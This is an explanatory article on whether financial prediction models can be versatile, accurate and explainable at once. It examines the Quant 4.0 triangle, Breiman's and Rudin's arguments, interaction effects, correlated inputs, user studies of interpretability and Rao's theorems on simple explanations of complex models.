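# The trade-off between versatility, accuracy and explainability in financial models

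## The claim that a model cannot be versatile, accurate and explainable at once

The proposed trade-off between versatility, accuracy and explainability is that a predictive model can have any two of these properties but not all three. Versatility is the range of tasks and domains that one model or method can serve. Accuracy is how well a model predicts cases that its makers did not use to build it. Explainability is how far a person can get true and understandable reasons for the model's outputs, by any method.

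Banks use models to predict which borrowers will default, funds use them to predict which shares will rise, and options desks use them to price contracts that have not traded all day. A model turns known facts (the inputs) into a prediction (the output). A slightly better prediction can be worth a lot of money. But a lender may have to give a reason for turning down an applicant, and a fund manager who cannot tell where last year's profit came from has little idea whether to expect it again. Some models, called interpretable or transparent models, are short enough for a person to read and follow. Others are black boxes, whose workings nobody can follow directly, even when every number in the model is available.

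### The triangle in "Quant 4.0"

The claim of a three-way trade-off comes from a paper on quantitative investment, the use of mathematical models to pick and trade investments. In *Quant 4.0* (2023, first posted in December 2022), Guo, Wang and colleagues set out a plan for the industry's next generation. They say the current generation relies on large neural networks, and that people who run such a network cannot tell where its returns come from or why it suddenly lost money. They therefore recommend methods for explaining black boxes, but warn that explainability involves a trade-off. They illustrate this with a triangle that has versatility, accuracy and explainability at its corners, and write that anyone who wants two of these must "sacrifice at least one apex".

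They call this an "impossible trinity". The phrase is familiar from international economics, where it means that a country cannot combine a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and its own monetary policy. Economists get that result from a model of how money moves between currencies. Guo and colleagues offer no derivation for theirs, and no measurements either. (Other trios are in circulation: *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with finance professionals, has accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding.)

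The claim is supported by only one example and one remark. The example is Einstein's equation E = mc², which gives the energy E of a mass m at rest, where c is the speed of light. The equation is accurate and easy to read, but is said to lack versatility because it applies only in specific domains of physics. This is an odd choice, since the equation holds for anything that has mass, from an electron to a star, and is narrow only in that it answers one question. Even a perfect example would not settle much, because the existence of a narrow, accurate and readable formula does not show that no model can be versatile, accurate and explainable at once.

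Building prior knowledge into a model can be seen as giving up some versatility to protect both accuracy and explainability. Suppose a lender builds in the rule that default risk never falls as debt rises. The model has fewer patterns to choose from, so it needs less data, and a loan officer will recognise the general relationship it finds between debt and risk. If the rule is wrong for some group of borrowers, the model will be wrong about them however much data the lender collects. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) makes the same argument about physical theories. The standard model of particle physics is explainable partly because physicists built a symmetry of space and time into it, and it could not describe a universe without that symmetry.

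However, prior knowledge does not always make a model much less versatile. The rule about debt is roughly as true of car loans as of mortgages, so a lender could use it for both. The rule certainly reduces flexibility, which is the range of input-output relationships a model can represent. Flexibility and versatility are easy to confuse, and much of the argument over the triangle depends on distinguishing them.

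The peer-reviewed journal version, *Quant 4.0* by Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), omits the three-way claim, along with the triangle, E = mc² and the remark about prior knowledge. It keeps the milder statement that making a model more explainable "has costs", and advises researchers to look for the most valuable explanations at the least loss in performance. This version is much shorter throughout and gives no reason for the cut, so the omission does not show that the claim was retracted.

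### The models in question

Testing the claim takes some acquaintance with half a dozen kinds of model.

Linear regression predicts a number with a weighted sum:

prediction = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here the x's are the inputs and the b's are their coefficients. The analyst picks the coefficients that minimize the squared errors on past data. Each coefficient is how much the prediction changes when its input rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same.

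Logistic regression does the same job for yes-or-no outcomes such as default. It computes a weighted sum z and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For example, a hypothetical lender might use z = −3 + 4D + 0.8M, where D is the share of income spent on debt payments and M is the number of payments missed in the past year. An applicant who spends a quarter of their income on debt payments and has missed no payments has a z of −2 and a default probability of about 12%. One missed payment raises z to −1.2 and the probability to about 23%.

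A credit scorecard is usually a logistic regression in a form that a clerk could use. The lender cuts each input into bands, turns the coefficients into whole numbers of points and prints the result as a table. An applicant with no missed payments might get 40 points, and an applicant with one missed payment might get 15. The clerk adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off.

A decision tree is a series of questions. Did the applicant miss a payment last year? If so, do debt payments take more than 30% of income? Each path ends in a group of past borrowers, and the prediction is that group's default rate. A tree can treat debt differently for people who have missed payments and people who have not, which the lender's weighted sum above cannot do.

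Boosted trees are many small trees added together. The computer fits one tree, calculates the remaining errors, fits a second tree to those errors, adds a fraction of its output to the total, and repeats the process, often for hundreds of rounds. A random forest also combines many trees, but it grows each one separately on a slightly altered version of the problem and then takes a vote or an average.

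A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, and the last layer produces the prediction. Guo and colleagues discuss a network with about ten billion weights for ranking some 4,000 stocks, and estimate that training and checking it once would take 100 specialised processors one to five days.

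### How analysts measure accuracy

A flexible model with enough adjustable numbers will fit chance patterns in past data along with the real one. This is called overfitting. Because the chance patterns will not recur, the fit on past data is a poor guide to accuracy. The usual remedy is to test the model on data that was not used to build it.

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) recalled in *Statistical Modeling* a 1970s project to predict the next day's ozone levels in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables. He used five years of data to build the models and kept back the last two years to test them. The final model raised too many false alarms, and the project failed. Without the test data, the failure might have been discovered only once the model was in use.

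In finance, the test data should also come later in time than the training data. Otherwise the model may be trained on information that was not yet available at the time it is tested on. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the record into successive blocks.

For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, a common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A model with an AUC of 0.75 puts three out of four such pairs in the right order.

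For numbers such as share returns, the usual measure is out-of-sample R², the share of variation in new data that a forecast accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of the forecast's squared errors) / (sum of the benchmark's squared errors)

R² measures a forecast against a very simple benchmark, often the historical average. A perfect forecast scores 1, one no better than the benchmark scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. R² values for return forecasts are tiny. Guo and colleagues put the correlation between predicted and actual returns at around 0.1 for an effective model that trades stocks daily. Squaring that gives an R² of about 0.01 at best, so even a model considered effective leaves about 99% of the variation unexplained.

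### One financial example for each side

Since "Quant 4.0" fills only one side of its triangle, and does it with physics, it is worth trying the claim on financial models.

Boosted trees are the obvious candidate for a model that is versatile and accurate but not explainable. A lender can use the same software for mortgage defaults, card fraud and late payments without specifying the shape of the relationships in advance. The example mostly holds, but the trees' lack of explainability is less clear-cut than it looks. Anyone can read a single small tree, but people cannot follow the sum of several hundred. Guo and colleagues list boosting under rule-based methods, which they describe as intrinsically explainable, while conceding that complicated rules are less explainable. Explainability covers reasons obtained by any method, so a separate procedure that correctly described the trees' behaviour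 would restore some of it.

Linear regression would then be versatile and explainable, since economists have applied it to almost every kind of numerical data and its coefficients can be read directly. Its accuracy depends on the data. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) describes work that began in 2007 to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using records that included dispatchers' typed notes and wiring data going back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods gave no improvement over logistic regression on this problem. Rudin adds that the readable model helped improve accuracy, because the power company's engineers could examine it and identify faults in the data.

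The explainability of a regression also has limits. Breiman gave the example of choosing the best five inputs out of thirty, which allows about 140,000 combinations. Many of them will typically fit within 1% of the best, but the inputs that appear to matter can be completely different from one to another. Reading such a model shows how it reaches its prediction, but it may be a poor guide to what drives defaults or returns.

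For accurate and explainable, the natural example is an option-pricing formula. An option is the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price on or before a set date. The Black–Scholes model of 1973 finds its value from the equation

∂V/∂t + ½σ²S² ∂²V/∂S² + rS ∂V/∂S − rV = 0

where V is the value of the option, S the price of the share, t time, r the interest rate on risk-free money, and σ the volatility, which measures how much the share price moves about. For options that the holder can use only on the final date, the solution is a short formula, and a trader with some mathematics can see how each input affects the price.

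Black–Scholes is weakest on accuracy. As Guo and colleagues explain in their history of the field, the model assumes that volatility is constant over the option's life. Traders can check this assumption by running the formula backwards to find the σ that would produce today's market price. If the assumption were right, all options on the same share would give the same σ, whatever their fixed price. In practice, σ usually varies with the fixed price, forming a smile or a slope on a graph. Later models let volatility vary at random and match the market better, but they are more complicated to understand. Black–Scholes is therefore exact under its assumptions but only approximate in a real market, so the example partly succeeds by the ordinary test of accuracy on new cases.

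The three examples also mix methods with finished models. Boosted trees and linear regression are methods that a bank has to fit afresh for each task, while Black–Scholes and E = mc² are finished formulas. A boosted-tree model trained on German car loans is as narrow as an option formula, and probably narrower. Boosting and regression are versatile as methods, but the models they produce are not. Among finished models, the only candidates for the versatile corner of the triangle are large general-purpose models that handle many tasks without retraining. The triangle is much more plausible if one switches between comparing methods and comparing finished models.

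### The older two-way trade-off

Later in the same paper, Guo and colleagues make a simpler claim that leaves out versatility. They write that making a model more explainable through its own structure usually makes it worse at predicting. Their chart places popular families of methods by performance and explainability. In their commentary, these range from linear models, which are easy to explain but predict poorly, to deep neural networks, which predict well but are hard to explain. They took part of the chart from earlier publications. The positions on it are a matter of judgement, and it gives no results for any method on any dataset.

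The chart and the triangle are hard to reconcile. A lender that cares only about car loans in one country has given up versatility, so according to the triangle it can have a model that is both accurate and explainable, but according to the chart it still has to choose. One way to reconcile them is to read the chart as applying only to firms that insist on versatility, since every method on it is a general one. Another is to suppose that the chart is really about flexibility.

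Versatility and flexibility do not always occur together. A scorecard method that works for mortgages, cards and car loans is versatile, but each scorecard can represent only sums of points. A neural network that a trading firm has trained on one exchange's order book is extremely flexible but has a single use. The two properties are connected because a method meant for many tasks should be able to represent many kinds of relationship if nobody specifies what each task looks like. Versatility then favours flexibility, which makes the model hard to read. When somebody does know what the task looks like, versatility no longer calls for that flexibility.

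The idea of a two-way trade-off between accuracy and explainability is much older than "Quant 4.0". Its best-known statement is a 2001 essay by Breiman, which divided statisticians into two cultures. The larger, 98% of the profession by Breiman's estimate, assumed that nature produced the data according to a simple equation. The other treated nature as unknown and judged algorithms only by how well they predicted new cases. Breiman sided with the second group, and listed financial data among the kinds on which simple equations usually lose accuracy. Breiman called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler explanations are better: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods."

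Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. To illustrate their interpretability, he described showing a tree about court delays to a room of Colorado judges. One branch was for a district that was slower than the rest, and on the way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." He gave random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can make sense of a vote among a hundred trees.

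The prediction grades are based on measurements. Breiman compared single trees with forests on ten data sets, counting mistakes on cases that were not used to build either. Forests cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising printed letters, from 5.9% to 2.9% with breast cancer records, and from 30.4% to 22.0% with types of glass. In predicting diabetes, they cut it only slightly, from 25.3% to 24.2%.

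Rudin has an explanation for results like the last one. Whether a person develops an illness or repays a loan depends partly on chance, whatever data a model has, whereas a picture of a letter contains the right answer. Where chance plays a large part, complex models tend to overfit, which forces analysts back to simpler ones, and many different models end up about equally good. If there are enough good models, some are likely to be simple. Rudin concludes that very small models do about as well as black boxes on most noisy problems with tabular data, a category that includes much of lending. The argument holds only if there is enough noise and the simple models can approximate the complex ones. Rudin has also spent years building interpretable models and cites much of that work as evidence. Breiman's breast cancer figures suggest that not every medical or financial dataset will behave like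 the diabetes one.

Rudin also objects that Breiman judged decision trees by a program called CART, which picks one question at a time by rule of thumb and never searches for the best tree overall. CART's B is therefore not a grade for decision trees in general. Similarly, a plain linear model is a weak representative of simple models. It must give each extra year of a borrower's age the same effect, whereas a slightly richer model could let the risk fall and then level off, and still fit on a sheet of paper.

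One of Breiman's own consulting projects is also hard to reconcile with the dilemma. The aim was to detect whether a chemical contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments. Standard methods did poorly. Breiman then studied how chlorine appears in these records, wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions based on what he learned, and had a computer build a single decision tree from them. The tree was right 95% of the time, both on compounds with chlorine and on those without. It was useless for anything else, so it illustrates the remark about prior knowledge better than E = mc² does.

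The practice of drawing the trade-off as a chart owes much to DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. In 2016 DARPA invited proposals for a programme on explainable artificial intelligence, which Gunning (2016) presented to would-be applicants that August in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The slides of Gunning (2017), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence XAI*, include a chart of learning methods by performance and explainability, much like the later one in "Quant 4.0". The chart is labelled "notional", meaning that DARPA was illustrating an idea and had not plotted any results. DARPA did not regard the pattern as fixed, since the programme was meant to fund new or modified methods that would produce explainable models.

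### A theorem, a tendency or a limit of present methods

"Quant 4.0" makes three claims that sound alike but differ in strength, and it takes different evidence to overturn each. It calls the combination of versatility, accuracy and explainability "impossible" when presenting the triangle. With the chart, it says that more explainability "usually leads to" worse prediction. Shortly afterwards, Guo and colleagues propose stopgaps for use "before the appearance of a brand-new machine learning model" that is both accurate and explainable, which suggests they think one could appear.

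If the claim is meant as a theorem, a single counterexample would refute it. Without further conditions, one is easy to imagine. Suppose that in every task a firm cares about, the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. Linear regression would then be explainable, versatile enough for all those tasks and as accurate as any model could be. A theorem therefore needs a premise about how complicated the world is and precise definitions of the three properties. The original claim came with neither, but other researchers have tried to supply them. Rao has proved theorems about simple explanations of complex models, and *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) presents a trade-off between four terms: the complexity of the environment, the performance of the AI, the faithfulness of explanations to what it does, and how interpretable they are. These terms do not include versatility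 in the sense of "Quant 4.0".

If the claim describes **an empirical tendency**, a single counterexample such as New York's manholes does not refute it. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) defines a trade-off as a case where no model in the set of accurate models is interpretable. Let E be the lowest error that any model achieves on a task, and ε the extra error the user would accept. The accurate models are those with an error of at most E + ε. If at least one of them is interpretable, the task has no trade-off. The claimed tendency is false if this holds for most of the tasks that matter.

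Much then depends on ε. A bank with millions of loans may care about a difference in AUC that a small lender would never notice. Finding one good interpretable model settles the question for a task, but failing to find one may only mean that nobody searched properly, as Rudin says of Breiman and CART. Fair comparisons need equal effort on both kinds of model, the same inputs and the same unseen data.

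**A limit of present methods.** On this reading, the trade-off is real today, but better techniques could remove it. Only a proof that no future method can do so would decisively refute this, because a persistent gap in accuracy could always be blamed on too little research. A gap that stayed the same size through decades of serious work would be weaker evidence against it. Some evidence supports this reading. When Breiman and colleagues published CART in 1984, computers could not search for the best small tree, so rules of thumb were the sensible choice. Rudin reports that programs can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large data sets.

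## How flexibility makes a model hard to read

A flexible model can let the effect of one input depend on the values of the others. This helps it fit complicated data, but it also means that a reader needs to know many more facts to follow the model.

### What people do when they read a model

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean. He separated three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that someone could put into words. The third kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For example, fitting a linear regression provably leads to a single solution, but nobody can guarantee in advance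 that training a deep neural network will work on a new problem.

A short credit scorecard does well on all three. Decision trees are harder to judge, because a tree with 1,024 leaves can sort an applicant with only ten questions. A clerk could run it by hand and still not know how it treats other applicants. Lipton suggests that simulatability may therefore need two versions, one based on the size of the whole model and one based on the computation needed for a single prediction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which uses Lipton's categories to sort current methods, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

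Readers of a model often want to know how its output would respond to a change in an input. A declined applicant, for example, may ask whether one fewer missed payment would have been enough for approval. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) treats the ability to answer such questions as part of decomposability, and measures it by asking people how a formula behaves when one variable moves within a range. These questions are easy if each input has a separate effect, but get harder with every interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

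### Splitting a model into effects

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) is a way of listing everything a model does with its inputs. It goes back to work by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1948, and rewrites a prediction function f with d inputs as a sum:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + … + f₁…d(x₁, …, x_d)

The constant f₀ is the average prediction. The single effect fⱼ is the average prediction at a given value of input j, minus f₀. The pair effect fⱼₖ is the average prediction at given values of inputs j and k, minus f₀ and the two single effects. Effects of three or more inputs are calculated the same way, by subtracting f₀ and all the smaller effects of those inputs. If the inputs are independent, this decomposition works for any function whose predictions have finite variance, including a black box.

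A model can have a separate effect for each input and each combination of inputs. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) gives the total for d inputs as 2ᵈ terms with the constant, or 2ᵈ − 1 without it. Ten inputs allow 10 single effects, 45 pairs and 120 triples, and 1,023 effects in all. Twenty inputs allow 190 pairs and 1,048,575 effects in all.

Basic linear regression has only the single effects, each a straight line. Lommers, El Harzli and Kim (2021), in *Confronting Machine Learning With Financial Research*, observe that most traditional models in economics have such restrictions, arguably because they make hypotheses easy to test. A flexible model drops these restrictions. Most of the million effects may still be zero or too small to matter, but a reader cannot tell which ones matter without checking.

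Interactions between pairs of inputs can be enough to make a model hard to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) examines a model of hourly bike rentals that includes the effects of single inputs and of selected pairs. To find the effect of the hour, a reader has to combine one curve with seven two-way charts. Moving from 8 am to 10 am on a working day lowers the predicted number of rentals by about 257 to 430, depending on the other inputs. A model without pairs would have a single curve for the hour, but that curve would blend the commuting peaks of working days with the midday peak of days off.

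The same paper asked 25 people how the prediction changes with the hour. They answered 34% of questions correctly from the curve and two-way charts, and 54% from a version with separate curves for different conditions, such as working days and days off. The 13 participants who rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning did no better with the two-way charts, getting 31% right. The sample is small, and the researchers did not balance the order in which people saw the two versions, so practice may explain part of the gap. But *FINCH* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with a different display. Its users all had a lot of experience in machine learning and still found the interactions the hardest part to read.

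### A worked example with four default rates

Suppose a lender groups past borrowers by two warning signs, high card use (a balance close to the card's limit) and a missed payment, and finds these default rates:

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal card use** | 2% | 6% |
| **High card use** | 5% | 14% |

High card use adds 3 points to the risk of people who have not missed a payment and 8 points to the risk of people who have. An additive model, which sums a separate effect for each input, has to add the same amount in both cases. On the probability scale it has the form

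risk = a + bC + cM

where C is 1 for high card use, M is 1 for a missed payment, and both are otherwise 0. The first three rates require a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4. The model then predicts 2 + 3 + 4 = 9% for borrowers with both signs, who actually default at a rate of 14%. The interaction is the missing 5 percentage points:

14 − 5 − 6 + 2 = 5

In any additive model this calculation gives zero because a, b and c cancel out, so no choice of the three numbers can fit all four rates. If the groups are the same size, the choice with the smallest squared error predicts 0.75% for neither sign, 6.25% for high card use only, 7.25% for a missed payment only and 12.75% for both. Each prediction is off by 1.25 percentage points, too low for the safest and riskiest borrowers and too high for the rest.

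Even when all four rates are known, "the effect of high card use" has more than one value. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) points out that the same function can be decomposed in many ways. One of them, the anchored decomposition, measures everything from a baseline case. If the baseline is a borrower with neither sign, high card use adds 3 points, a missed payment adds 4 and the combination adds another 5. Functional ANOVA measures from the average instead. If the four groups are the same size, the average is 6.75%, and going from normal to high card use adds 5.5 points, halfway between the 3 it adds without a missed payment and the 8 it adds with one. Both decompositions reproduce the table exactly.

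The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. Logistic regression adds up effects on the scale of z = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of default. On that scale the four rates become −3.892, −2.944, −2.752 and −1.815, and the interaction is only −0.011. A logistic regression with no interaction term that matched the first three rates would predict 14.1% for borrowers with both signs, close to the actual 14%. On a scale of ratios the interaction is negative. High card use multiplies the baseline risk by 2.5 and a missed payment multiplies it by 3, so the two together would give 15%, slightly more than the actual rate.

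The lender could therefore truthfully report a large interaction or almost none, depending on the scale. The model is simple on the z scale, but expected losses depend on probabilities, and high card use still changes those much more for some borrowers than for others. Changing the scale also cannot remove every interaction. If high card use raised the risk of people with missed payments and lowered it for everyone else, the effects would not add up on any scale that kept borrowers in the same order of risk.

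### Where trees and networks hide the effects

A single small tree would make the interaction easy to see. It would split first on missed payments, then on card use within each branch, and its four leaves would show the four default rates.

Boosting spreads the same information across many trees. A model of 500 trees, each six questions deep, can have up to 32,000 leaves, because each tree has up to 2⁶ = 64. The depth limit rules out effects that involve more than six inputs, but with 20 inputs that still leaves 60,459 possible effects. The joint effect of card use and missed payments is the sum of many small adjustments from every tree that has both questions on one path. One tree might divide borrowers at 70% of their card limit and another at 83%, while a third might include the question only for people under thirty. Following one applicant through the model takes up to 3,000 comparisons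 and shows only how the model treats that applicant.

The number of leaves sometimes exaggerates how hard a model is to read. If every tree has only one question, each tree depends on one input and the model is additive, however many trees there are. An analyst can add up all the trees that depend on card use and plot the total as a single curve.

In a neural network, one unit is enough to produce an interaction. The expression max(0, C + M − 1) equals 1 when both warning signs are present and 0 otherwise, so the formula

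risk = 2 + 3C + 4M + 5 × max(0, C + M − 1)

gives all four default rates. A network in this form would be easy to read, but ordinary training does nothing to favour it. The same 5 points could come from one unit that adds 12 and another that subtracts 7, or from fifty units that also depend on age and income. A layer of 100 units with 20 inputs has 2,000 weights, and every input feeds into every unit. Few of these weights mean anything on their own, which is why some researchers look for concepts in whole groups of units instead. The network fails Lipton's test of decomposability even though the lender can print out every number in it.

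### Correlated inputs

Hoeffding's decomposition assumes that the inputs are independent, but in finance they rarely are. Lommers and colleagues note that many of the variables used to describe financial markets are correlated because the markets are so interconnected.

Suppose every borrower's card limit is exactly a fifth of their income. One model lowers the predicted risk by 1 point for each extra $10,000 of income and ignores the limit. Another ignores income and lowers the risk by 1 point for each extra $2,000 of limit. A third lowers the risk by 2 points for each extra $10,000 of income and raises it by 1 point for each extra $2,000 of limit. With suitable constants, the three models make identical predictions for every borrower in the data, but the first treats a high limit as irrelevant, the second as a good sign and the third as a bad sign. Real card limits do not follow income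 this closely, so real data can help to choose between the models, but the evidence comes from the minority of borrowers whose limits are out of line with their incomes.

The ambiguity remains even after the lender chooses one model. The effect of a high limit could mean the average prediction for people who have high limits, who also tend to have high incomes. Or it could mean the change in the prediction when an analyst raises the limit and leaves income alone. For a poor borrower, that second calculation relies on the model's prediction for a low income and a high limit, a combination that was rare in its data. Calculating Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, requires the same choice.

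Mathematicians have extended the decomposition to correlated inputs, but with weaker properties. In 2011, *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* noted that several earlier proposals had not defined it unambiguously. Its own version is "hierarchically orthogonal", meaning that a pair effect must be uncorrelated with the single effects of the same two inputs, but the single effects of income and card limit, for example, may be correlated with each other. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) proves that a unique decomposition exists under two mild conditions, one of which excludes inputs that determine each other perfectly, like the card limits above. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute the effects for continuous inputs. It assumes that every combination of values within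 the inputs' ranges has at least some minimum probability density, which is doubtful for very low incomes with very high card limits.

Even when a definition gives a unique answer, it may still be the wrong answer for the reader. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) discusses a function whose true single effects are x₁ and x₂. If the inputs are correlated, any version of functional ANOVA that forces the single effects to be uncorrelated must produce different effects. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) says that measures of each input's importance also lose some of their good properties when they are adapted to correlated inputs.

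Linear models have this problem too. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The weight on vaccination is easy to read in each case, but a reader who takes it as the vaccine's effect could be badly misled.

### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable. With enough inputs or rules, any of them can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

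In *How Simple Can It Get?*, for example, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) trained an equation to predict loan defaults by multiplying 42 inputs, each raised to its own power. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of 42 terms. Every term is visible, but there are far too many to take in. The researchers then removed the inputs with the smallest powers, which left seven. On new loans, the short equation was almost as accurate as the long one, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.885 instead of 0.886. Guessing would score about 0.10 here on this measure, which is used for rare outcomes. The seven inputs include the interest received so far and the size of the last payment, so the model could monitor existing loans but not screen applicants.

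Lumadjeng and colleagues also rewrote the short equation as a sentence listing what raises and lowers risk, as a points table, and as a simple count of warning signs. They showed all four forms, for this model and one for detecting fraud, to 36 people, mostly finance professionals and AI researchers. For every form, at least 92% of answers about how a given condition affected the prediction were correct, but people rated the other three as easier than the equation. The finance professionals most often preferred the sentence, while the researchers preferred points or counts. The points table for loans performed worse than the equation, scoring only 0.329. Its cut-offs were fixed at the median of each input, though, so a properly designed scorecard might lose much less.

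At the other extreme, a model can have thousands of parameters and still be easy to read. Some additive models use a separate neural network for each input. The weights of the network for a borrower's debt ratio are hard to interpret, but that network has one input and one output, so a single curve shows everything it does. A loan officer can read the effect of any debt ratio off the curve. Modelers choose the additive design for this reason.

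### Experiments on whether people follow simpler models better

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), the largest of these studies, supports part of the case for simple models. It reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. In the first two, most participants saw a model with either two or eight inputs, and with its coefficients either visible or hidden. The models gave the same rounded predictions for the apartments used in the main comparisons, so only the presentation differed.

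People who saw the two-input model with its coefficients were the best at guessing what it would predict. However, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, and on typical apartments both groups would have done better by following their model's predictions exactly. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing, worse than those who saw none. The coefficient on the total number of rooms may have been especially confusing, because it was negative as a result of that number's correlation with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms.

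The models also had a flaw that the researchers used as a test. The two-input model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model values a one-bedroom apartment of 726 square feet with three bathrooms at $1,516,000. The value of a third bathroom surely depends on the number of bedrooms, but the model has no term for this interaction. People who could see the coefficients corrected this overestimate less than people who could not. The difference disappeared in an experiment where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and again when a message warned them that the apartment was unusual. Seeing the coefficients probably distracted people from the apartment itself. But the researchers had designed the test by reading the coefficients to find where the model would go wrong. An analyst looking for faults may get much more out of a readable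 model than a customer using it.

The kind of complexity matters as well as the amount. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, while each newly defined concept added about six. Neither significantly changed how often people were right. People were right less often when asked whether a change in the inputs would alter the recommendation than when asked for the recommendation itself. The researchers analysed data from only 367 of the 900 recruits, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already use the rules reasonably well.

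*Rules or Weights?* (2026) tested 340 people with simplified explanations of an AI's decisions, which agreed with the AI 90% of the time. The explanations were either decision trees two or three questions deep or weighted sums of three or six inputs. The study found no significant effect of size within this narrow range, and the best format depended on the data and the task. When people predicted the AI's decisions about mushrooms with the explanation in front of them, they were right 79% of the time with a tree and 66% with weights. When they had to change an input to reverse a decision about wine, they succeeded 27% of the time with a tree and 44% with weights.

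People can also predict some models that they cannot read. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people social media posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without describing the algorithm. Participants then guessed which of two new posts it would rank higher. They were right 85% of the time when the algorithm followed a single familiar idea and applied it much as they would, and 54% of the time otherwise. They could predict a ranking by writing quality, as scored by a large language model, but not a ranking by the share of commas in a post's punctuation, even though that needs only simple counting. Some participants predicted well with the wrong theory of how the algorithm worked, because likes, views and reposts tend to rise together. People are less likely to predict credit models this way, since most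 can recognise good writing but few have a feel for the difference between a 6% and a 14% risk of default.

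## What has been proved about simple explanations of complex models

A lender that uses a black-box model may want a short summary that people can read instead of the model itself. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves two theorems about how closely such a summary can match the model. Other researchers have studied how long it takes to compute an explanation.

### The shortest program for a model

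In the theorems, a model is a function f that gives an output for every possible input. An explanation is a simpler function g that approximates f and that people can understand. "We refused you because of your missed payment" does not count as an explanation in this sense, because it gives no output for other applicants.

Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces the thing described. If a lender refused everyone with a missed payment, a one-line program can reproduce a list of a million of its decisions from the applications. If the decisions follow no pattern, the program has to contain the whole list. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) explains that K is never much larger than the thing described, because a program can always contain the whole thing. The choice of programming language changes K by at most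 a fixed number of bits. No general method can compute K, and a short program is not always easy to read, but a summary that needs a very long program is too complicated for a person to take in.

By the Complexity Gap Theorem, if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x. If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) could then be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

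The theorem is correct, but nearly true by definition. It is also weak, since a single disagreement of any size satisfies it. Suppose a lender takes a scorecard that gives default probabilities and adds a patternless amount, below 0.001 percentage points, to the result for each possible applicant. No short program can compute the new model, because it would have to store all those amounts. Yet the old scorecard still matches the new model to within 0.001 percentage points.

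### The Regulatory Impossibility Theorem

Rao's other main theorem is that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible explanation error at the same time. The proof starts from the most complicated explanation that people can follow. If regulators put no limit on capabilities, they will allow some models far more complex than that explanation. By the Complexity Gap Theorem, any explanation that people can follow must disagree with such a model somewhere. The error there is at least the smallest distance between the model's output and any other possible output. Rao asserts that this distance is more than negligible if the model is complex enough.

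The last step is faulty because the distance between possible outputs depends on the type of output, not on the model's complexity. If the model can only approve or refuse, any disagreement between the model and its explanation is a wrong decision, and the proof works. If the model gives a probability, the explanation can differ from it by an arbitrarily small amount, so the proof doesn't guarantee any minimum error. For example, the scorecard with tiny additions is a complex model with a simple and almost perfect explanation.

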